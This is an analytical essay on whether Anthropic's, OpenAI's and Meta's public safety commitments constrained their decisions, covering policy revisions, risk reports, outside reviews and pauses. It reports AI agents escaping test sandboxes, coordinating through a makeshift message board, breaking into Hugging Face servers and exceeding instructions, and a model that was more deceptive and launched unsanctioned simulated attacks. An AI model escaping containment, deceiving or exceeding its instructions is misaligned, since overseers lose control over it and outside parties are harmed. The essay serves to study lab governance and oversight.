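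Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five participants had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

Following up only with people who gave alarming answers biases the result even if nobody pressures them. If two people overstated the model's danger because they misread the question, and two understated it for the same reason, Anthropic would correct only the first two. METR had no reason to think the follow-ups involved strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of them.

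The remaining 15 answers are also weak evidence about whether the risk was very low, since each of those 15 people could have thought the chance was 40%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because it had found in its own experiments that software developers misjudge how much AI helps them.

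METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its argument was poor. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could a small team writing a survey in a hurry.

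The survey is also an imperfect test of Karnofsky's claim, because AI R&D-4 didn't carry the penalty he described. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to write a case about the risks from misaligned models, and the company published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 anyway. The thresholds that did carry the penalty were CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5. METR didn't review the weapons sections of the risk report that Anthropic published alongside its new policy, but it did object that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, which is close to what AI R&D-5 covered. That omission is more worrying than a badly worded question, although a pause was no longer at stake when the report came out.

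### What the promise achieved

Karnofsky also believes the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, or trick past their safeguards, for help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers gave priority to classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, largely because the policy pressured them to.

After the classifiers were invented, engineers still had to build them into Anthropic's products, run them cheaply and keep them up to date. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who got exemptions, and make sure companies offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same checks. These people had different managers and other priorities. A public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate.

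Anthropic also published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When somebody proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Staff therefore cited the promise when they argued about what to do, which suggests it had some force.

The results for security were more mixed. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it took effort away from duller and perhaps more useful security work. He says the sense of urgency disappeared for the higher thresholds. The goals were so daunting that staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

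Even the classifiers had a large gap in coverage. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. The gap had lasted 11 months, so it must have begun while the old promise was still in force. The promise had led Anthropic to build a strong safeguard, but not to check that it was on everywhere.

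### What replaced the promise

Karnofsky argued that the old system of thresholds had served three purposes at once: recommending what would make AI safe worldwide, assessing risk in public, and pushing Anthropic to improve its own safeguards. Anthropic separated these purposes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, but doesn't promise to follow the most demanding ones if other companies don't. It sets its own goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It can change these goals, but says it will try not to weaken one merely because it can't meet it. It also publishes regular risk reports that describe the current level of danger and cover models it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to explain why in a risk report, compare its safeguards with those of its competitors, and describe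 what it did to alert the public.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, stated more clearly that the company was free to pause whenever it saw fit. It also clarified the threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic said some readers had taken "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when the phrase meant doubling the overall pace at which AI capabilities improve.

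Anthropic said that neither change significantly altered the policy's substance, but the two readings of the threshold differ greatly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated the gap. AI progress depends on both computing power and methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these count equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so that speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. Since discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, Cotra's final guess was about ten times. She noted that Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times. On the productivity reading, which required only a doubling, Anthropic would have been far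 past the threshold.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of risk reports. The trust also has to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

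The roadmap has had some early success. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding as many serious jailbreaks internally as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It was moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October by building an automated system and comparing it with bounties run between April and September. This fits Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results. But Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

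### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics replied that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever pausing becomes inconvenient. One argued that a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, rather than on a capability threshold, because they would rewrite the policy if they didn't. On this view, Anthropic should have described the policy from the start as an internal document shared for transparency.

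Others objected to Karnofsky's description of the rewrite as the normal evolution of a first draft. They had expected Anthropic to adjust particular safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the pause, which they saw as the policy's main safety benefit. One said that people had relied on the promise and had even made career decisions because of it.

Karnofsky answered that nobody should have expected a completely new kind of policy to change only in its details. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, since this revision had taken him a year of hard work. He thought there was probably some truth in the claim that people had relied on the promise, but he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what and who had acted on it.

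A year of internal argument suggests that the promise had some force. It may have restrained the company by making change slow. But outsiders had no part in that process, and Anthropic dropped the promise when its leaders thought they might soon cross the thresholds at which keeping it would have hurt the company.

The shortage of specific examples is only weak evidence that few people relied on the promise, because people seldom publish their reasons for taking a job. Anthropic's chief executive has since given the critics some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits had joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He didn't name the pause as one of those practices. But if Anthropic recruits people on the strength of its safety practices, it should expect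 them to treat those practices as promises.

Karnofsky is most persuasive when he argues that a policy like this wouldn't make any leading AI company slow down much on its own. He also describes a wide grey zone in which a company can't show that its models are safe and can't convince anyone else that they're dangerous. A company that paused there would look alarmist, and its rivals would carry on. If he is right, the old promise would have given people false comfort for years and then failed when it was needed.

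In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI came down narrowly on his side. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it also points out that the new documents still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. (How far a lab should bind itself in general is a separate question.)

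### Are risk reports more candid without the penalty?

Karnofsky expected that risk reports would be easier to write honestly once a bad finding no longer had drastic consequences. The August 2026 report gives him some support, because Anthropic disclosed two changes that a company wouldn't have volunteered if it only wanted to reassure people. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) compared the report with the February edition. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and had revised its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the classifier gap.

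However, Anthropic had begun publishing such reports before it dropped the promise. It released its 2025 pilot report with an internal review and a review by METR, so it could be fairly open while the promise was still in place, at least when no required decision was at stake.

The reports are also less precise than Anthropic said they would be. Anthropic announced that the reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the headline claims of the August edition are in words. Anthropic argued that severe, pervasive misalignment it had failed to notice was "very unlikely", and that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to mitigate any catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed. Reading these phrases as 2% and 60% gives a 0.8% chance of misalignment that the safeguards wouldn't contain, while reading them as 5% and 50% gives 2.5%, about three times as much.

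Outside review has been useful but uneven. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight because they saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. As thezvi noted, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request a review of the August report.

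METR had much better access when it examined the section on automated research, which produced an unusually direct comparison of a lab's public statements with its private writing.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level that mattered for its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

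The public statement was consistent with that estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it presented a close call as a settled fact. Progress like this is hard to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated a factor of about two for October, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If the August estimate was about as uncertain, and equally likely to be too high or too low, there was about a 47% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that 1.97 was probably too high would lower that chance somewhat.

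METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's judgement was wrong, but the company sounded more certain than those researchers were.

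The promise to pause can't explain this gap, because Anthropic had dropped it months earlier. The company still had other reasons to play down the acceleration, including the wish to avoid alarming the public or helping competitors. It cited the concern about competitors when it removed material from METR's wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check much of the evidence behind METR's stated confidence.

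### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic changed its position within weeks. Much of the change appeared in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The dates below come mainly from Zinner's account of it.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
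| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | The company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The last two statements are compatible, because Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. It can have a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of it and further acceleration seems likely. Basing the decision on expectations makes sense, since results arrive only after the research that produced them, but it means the decision rests on forecasts that outsiders mostly can't see. Zinner found no separate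 announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Nine months after removing the penalty, Anthropic declared that it had met the new version of the threshold, based on a forecast and before any single model qualified. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on Karnofsky's claim, because the new threshold resembles AI R&D-5, which he said the company had been under great pressure not to declare crossed.

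This is still only one case, and other explanations are at least as good. The evidence of acceleration had become stronger, and METR had published its review five days earlier. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, which gives them a strong reason to disclose a risk. A company selling shares may also be willing to tell investors that its research is speeding up.

The declaration still had consequences, but they were lighter than before. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats, including threats from its own models. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. It still makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

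On 30 November, Anthropic partly paused anyway. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Karnofsky had predicted that such a policy would not make any leading company slow development much on its own. The pause doesn't refute him, because it covers general release, not development, and Anthropic presented it as voluntary. But it is evidence against the fear that a lab without a binding promise will never hold anything back.

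In the essay announcing voluntary steps, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This promise is much harder to break than the old one, because it depends only on what the company believes and specifies no test result that would have to change that belief.

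## When did OpenAI's public statements bind it, and when did they not?

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model, as its published safety policy required. The policy only partly explains the slowdown, because OpenAI had already halted some training after its AI agents broke into another company. Two other public statements constrained OpenAI much less. It announced erotica for adult ChatGPT users, then shelved the plan about five months later. It also promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, but people close to the team in charge said the team never got anything near that.

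### The promise about Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens up an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

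In practice, High and Critical models differ mainly in when their safeguards have to work. A High model needs them before release, along with some security controls during development. Critical systems "also require safeguards that sufficiently minimize associated risks during development", whether or not OpenAI plans to release the systems. This makes sense especially for hacking, since a model that can break into well-defended systems could do so from inside the lab.

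For each Critical threshold, OpenAI also wrote that it would "halt further development" until it specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had no such standard in April 2025. Taken literally, this halt could end once OpenAI wrote the standard, although the main requirement would still apply.

OpenAI also kept some discretion over its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether they are sufficient, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. The advisory group is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own, but it would have to say so publicly, judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective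 than the rival.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first pause followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards turned down to see their full ability. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks found a way onto the internet, left one another notes on an improvised message board and searched for the answers. From 10 July, they worked their way into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

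OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. But the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't realize that the agents were communicating, so they fixed the outage and restarted the tests. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that public optimism kept the earlier warning from reaching them.

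OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity".

At that point, OpenAI had not said that any of its models might be Critical. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates this first halt to July, which would mean it began before the company reached any judgement about Astra.

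### From "might be Critical" to release

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for hacking. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert opinion. Astra was on the market less than four weeks after the announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
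|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face break-in |
| July to August | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical, its first model at that level |
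| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

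### What came from the accident and what came from the framework

OpenAI separated the two causes fairly carefully in its documents, especially in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published on 18 August 2026.

| Measure | What OpenAI linked it to |
|---|---|
| Stopping models that could run code or reach the internet from research clusters | The break-in |
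| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The break-in |
| Strictest security level for all work on Astra | The 7 August judgement |
| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools, and not only training and tests | The 7 August judgement |
| Pausing Astra work that didn't meet the new controls | The 7 August judgement |
| Holding back the largest training run until 28 August | Both |

The hold on the largest run is the hardest to classify. In its account of the break-in, OpenAI listed delays to such runs as part of its response. But on 1 September, it described the larger runs as training for future versions of Astra, which it had held back while it set higher security standards for them.

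The company was less careful when it spoke to reporters. On 18 August it told them that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). This is defensible as a description of the whole package but misleading about the two-week pause, which OpenAI later said it had made after the incident to harden its training systems. A lab has an obvious reason to prefer this description, because planned safeguards sound better than a response to an accident.

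OpenAI said the pause didn't cover all research, training or products, but it was still expensive. The new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Unlike a stated probability, "cannot rule out" means only that the chance is too high to dismiss. If OpenAI considered the Critical level ruled out once its probability fell below 5%, for example, its statement of 7 August would be true at 6%, 50% or 95%.

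The phrase also depends on both how dangerous the model is and how little the lab knows about it. A lab that has barely tested a powerful model can't rule out much, while one that has tested it thoroughly may be able to rule out a lot. So the statement can become false if the model turns out to be weak or if the lab turns out to have good evidence that it is. The statement places the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe. OpenAI could act without showing that Astra was dangerous, but would have had to show that it wasn't in order to carry on as before.

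This is a sensible trigger for precautions as long as "ruled out" means that the chance is too low to justify them. A lab that used the same phrase but privately treated any chance below 40% as ruled out would sound just as cautious while accepting far more risk.

OpenAI's 7 August statement gave no probability, so nobody can score it. OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra was Critical. If it had given that outcome a 90% chance on 7 August, its Brier score would have been 0.01, and if it had said 10%, the score would have been 0.81. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was nearly certain in early August and put it mildly, or had serious doubts and acted anyway.

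OpenAI seems to have acted at least as early as it had promised. In the framework, it said it would start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. It acted when it couldn't rule out a danger, and such a danger may be well short of likely. Anthropic had used much the same standard when it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

But the vagueness helped OpenAI too. Its promise to halt development applied to models that had reached the Critical level. While Astra was only possibly Critical, the company could pause only the work that fell short of its new controls, and by 18 August some Astra training had resumed under those controls. Then, on 1 September, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so the promise to halt never clearly applied.

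For models that are only forecast to become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards and extreme caution, but not a halt. A charge of evasion therefore fits the text less well than the more generous view that a well-run lab should build safeguards while the classification is pending. The charge could still be made because OpenAI was defining its new security requirements in the weeks after 7 August, so any development of Astra in that period went ahead without a finished Critical standard. The generous reading also means that a lab can avoid the halt altogether by waiting until the safeguards are ready to announce that a model is Critical.

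### Who decided that the safeguards were sufficient?

What OpenAI's promise requires depends mostly on the word "sufficiently", and OpenAI decides what that means. Its framework doesn't give a number for how much protection is sufficient. Before release, OpenAI published figures including Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a big improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the test requests may have been unusually hard to refuse. OpenAI also had other defences, including classifiers and restrictions on who could use the most advanced hacking abilities.

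Later evidence was mixed. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says that Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but quotes one of the institute's researchers as saying it also attacked targets it had described as real. This fits poorly with OpenAI's launch-day claim that Astra was the world's most aligned model. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because a safeguard can contain a badly behaved model, but it makes the judgement of 1 September look like a closer call than it sounded.

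OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, though it did not promise to. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when Astra may already have reached the Critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was therefore writing the rules for Critical models at a time when they would affect its next product.

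### Pauses that the framework didn't require

OpenAI stopped again on 25 September, when it paused training of its latest models a few hours after disclosing that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a separate event on 20 September, when an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filters. Condon reported that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

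Days later, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models, she said, and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. The news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

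The cancellation is evidence against carry-over from publicity to decisions. OpenAI had spent September promoting Astra as exceptionally well aligned. If that publicity had distorted its judgement, the distortion should have appeared in its assessment of the model's next version. Instead, the company concluded that the new version was worse and said so at an embarrassing time. It showed less reluctance than research on commitment would suggest. Perhaps the test results were too bad to dispute, and a milder decline might have been easier to explain away. Jackson raises the suspicion that such announcements are meant to excite investors, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to news about safety.

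The two pauses in training and the cancellation did not depend on a capability threshold. The framework may still have played some part in the cancellation, because poor alignment weakens the case that a Critical model's safeguards are sufficient. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a broader explanation in August, writing that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. Almost any amount of action would satisfy that promise, but OpenAI seems to have acted on it and gave something up to do so.

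OpenAI may have paused partly to keep its own staff. Andrew Freedman, the head of an AI safety nonprofit, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Competition gave OpenAI a reason not to pause, since Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

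The break-ins seem to have done more than the framework to make OpenAI stop. The framework had more influence between the stop and the release, when it gave OpenAI a category for Astra, a reason to announce the judgement within a day, and conditions to meet before launch. OpenAI might have taken the same steps without it, since the company had just lost control of its agents and had plenty of other reasons to tighten security around a model that was better at hacking.

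### Erotica for verified adults

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults in December, as part of a principle he called "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive because of worries about users' mental health, and he said the company had since mitigated the serious problems. He said it would be rolling out age checks more fully by December, so the plan depended on those checks being good enough within about ten weeks.

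OpenAI was estimating people's ages from how they used ChatGPT, and the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, which would have given them adult access. A company can reduce this error by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but then more adults have to prove their age, which the principle was meant to spare them.

The Journal also reported that OpenAI's outside advisers on wellbeing had objected strongly in January. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find a way to use it. The advisers had no power to stop the project.

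In December, OpenAI delayed the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again without setting a new date, saying that other work mattered more to more users. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely.

There is some reason to think the announcement kept OpenAI working on the project for longer than it should have. Had OpenAI said nothing in October, it could have dropped the idea after the January warnings and few people would have noticed. Instead, it continued for roughly two more months, and even when it announced the March delay, it repeated that it believed in the principle. But the project also had a commercial purpose. Rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI already offered sexualized chatbots, and a company that expected to make money from erotica might have continued for just as long without announcing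 it.

Any effect was small. OpenAI seems to have kept lowering the project's priority, which is the opposite of escalation. The outcome looks more like decoupling, since OpenAI kept the principle but gave up the product.

The case also counts against the idea that public confidence spreads into decisions. Altman had sounded sure in October, and his confidence may have affected the schedule, but when the deadline came, the company held the feature back because of its test results.

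### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate to the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period. (Compute is computing power, which AI researchers need for almost every experiment.)

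The wording of this promise leaves a lot open. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. It then owed the team 20 units by July 2027. Spread evenly, that is 5 units a year, so the team should have received about 4 in the ten months before OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. But OpenAI never said it would spread the computing evenly, so it could have provided almost nothing in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule. The promise also covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later rose tenfold, the 20% would become 2% of the new total.

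Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total never came close to the promised 20%. A person from the team told TechCrunch that the company had often refused requests for even a fraction of that amount.

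Three months later, in response to questions from a group of US senators, OpenAI said the pledge had always applied to safety work across the whole company rather than to a single team. Altman said the same on X. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the computing power for one problem, the alignment of superintelligence. "Safety" is much broader and could include stopping today's chatbot from giving dangerous advice, work that a company selling a chatbot would have to pay for anyway.

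OpenAI's answer therefore made the promise easier to keep, a year after the company had received credit for making it. Outsiders can't establish whether OpenAI literally broke the promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and nobody outside the company has figures for how much compute it had secured in 2023 or has since used for safety. If Kahn's sources are right, though, the pledge didn't guarantee the new team the resources to do its work, which a reader in 2023 would have expected it to do.

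The pledge may still have had some force inside OpenAI. People on the team evidently took it seriously enough to complain to journalists when they didn't get the chips. But its sponsors were in a weak position to enforce it. Sutskever lost his board seat in November 2023 after helping to remove Altman, who returned within days, and Leike could only ask for chips that other people controlled.

### Why one statement held better than the others

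| | Safeguards for Critical models | Erotica for adults | 20% of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific it was | Named abilities and what should follow, but left "sufficiently" to OpenAI | Named a feature, a month and a condition | Named a share, but no schedule, and OpenAI later broadened the purpose |
| Who could check it | Anyone could see the designation and the release; only staff and invited testers could examine most of the safeguards | Anyone with a ChatGPT account | Only people with access to internal records |
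| What breaking it cost | Possible legal trouble, lost staff and lost trust | Some embarrassment and disappointed users | A prominent resignation, bad press and questions from senators |
| Who could stop the work | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from the safety group and oversight by a board committee | OpenAI's leadership; outside advisers could only warn | OpenAI's leadership, which controlled the chips |

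Being specific wasn't enough to make a statement binding. The erotica announcement was the easiest of the three to check because it named a feature and a month, but OpenAI dropped the plan anyway. Anyone could see that December had passed without the feature, yet OpenAI suffered little for it, and many people were relieved. Launching on time and then having to explain how children had gained access would have been far worse for the company.

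The computing pledge had the opposite weakness. Breaking it might have done OpenAI considerable harm if anyone could have proved it at the time. Nobody could, so the harm came late, through resignations and leaks, after OpenAI had already disbanded the team.

The framework's advantage was that OpenAI tied the safeguards to something it wanted. Work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls stayed on pause, so researchers who wanted to resume and anyone who wanted to sell the model had a reason to get the safeguards built. But training and product launches could go ahead as before, and probably faster, if the Superalignment team never got its chips. Breaking the framework could also have legal consequences, because California has required large AI developers to comply with their published safety frameworks since January 2026. No comparable rule covered the 2023 pledge when OpenAI made it.

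This explanation is only a plausible guess, because there are just three cases and they differ in at least four ways. They also come from different years, and OpenAI had just had a very public scare in August 2026.

In all three cases, the same small group of leaders made the final decision. Even the government learned of the plan to delay Astra only because OpenAI volunteered it, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So none of these statements has yet forced OpenAI's leaders to do something they clearly didn't want to do. After July, they had good reasons of their own to slow down, and the pause on the largest run lasted only weeks. A harder test would be a Critical model that needed a year of work on safeguards, with no recent accident to prompt caution and a rival about to launch.

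OpenAI may have different rules by then. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", and said that the company was working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would apply to every such run, whether or not anyone had judged the model Critical, so OpenAI could no longer avoid it by delaying that judgment. It would also be easier to check than a rule that depends on the word "sufficiently", at least for anyone OpenAI allowed to see the documents.

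## Did Meta's public certainty decide what it built and released?

Meta's public certainty was a poor guide to its decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued that open AI models were safer than closed ones, but in 2026 Meta kept its strongest models closed and opened weaker ones. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, insisted that large language models could not lead to human-level intelligence, but Meta kept building larger ones. LeCun's views did shape his own group's research, though he held them before he became so outspoken.

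### Zuckerberg's case for open models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a company publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it privately and train it further, and the company can't take it back. Meta built its reputation in AI on the open-weight Llama models, which it began releasing in 2023. (Meta usually calls such models "open source", though strictly the term requires more than weights.)

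Zuckerberg made his fullest case for open source in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling open source "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. He argued that open models should cause fewer accidents because outsiders can inspect them. He also thought they should be safer against deliberate misuse, because if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can run them on far more computers than a criminal can. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his conclusion that open source "will be safer than the alternatives".

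The second part depends on whether defenders can turn extra computing power into protection. That is plausible for hacking, where a bank can use the same model to find and fix its flaws before attackers use them. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because one successful attack could be enough and more computers don't make a population immune.

Meta also had commercial reasons for openness in 2024. Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, and that in such a competitive field, the company wouldn't lose much of an advantage by giving one model away. Openness fit both his stated beliefs and Meta's interests, so it isn't possible to tell from the Llama releases which of them was responsible.

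The letter sounded more certain than Zuckerberg's full position. On a podcast three months earlier, he had said that Meta wouldn't open a model if its abilities changed so much that opening it would be irresponsible. In the letter, he also predicted that Llama models would be the "most advanced in the industry" from 2025. But Llama 4 disappointed developers that April, and *Life After Llama* recounts allegations that its training data had contained benchmark answers.

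Zuckerberg's wording changed in a July 2025 letter, where he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* treated the phrase as a significant shift, but he told investors that his thinking hadn't particularly changed.

The discussion inside Meta seems to have changed before its public wording did. About two weeks before the letter, the New York Times reported that leaders of Meta's new superintelligence lab, including its newly hired head, Alexandr Wang, had discussed abandoning Behemoth, Meta's largest open model, and developing a closed one instead. If the report is right, this is the reverse of carry-over, because Meta's leaders deliberated privately first and Zuckerberg adjusted his public language afterwards.

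### The releases of 2026

| Date in 2026 | What Meta did |
|---|---|
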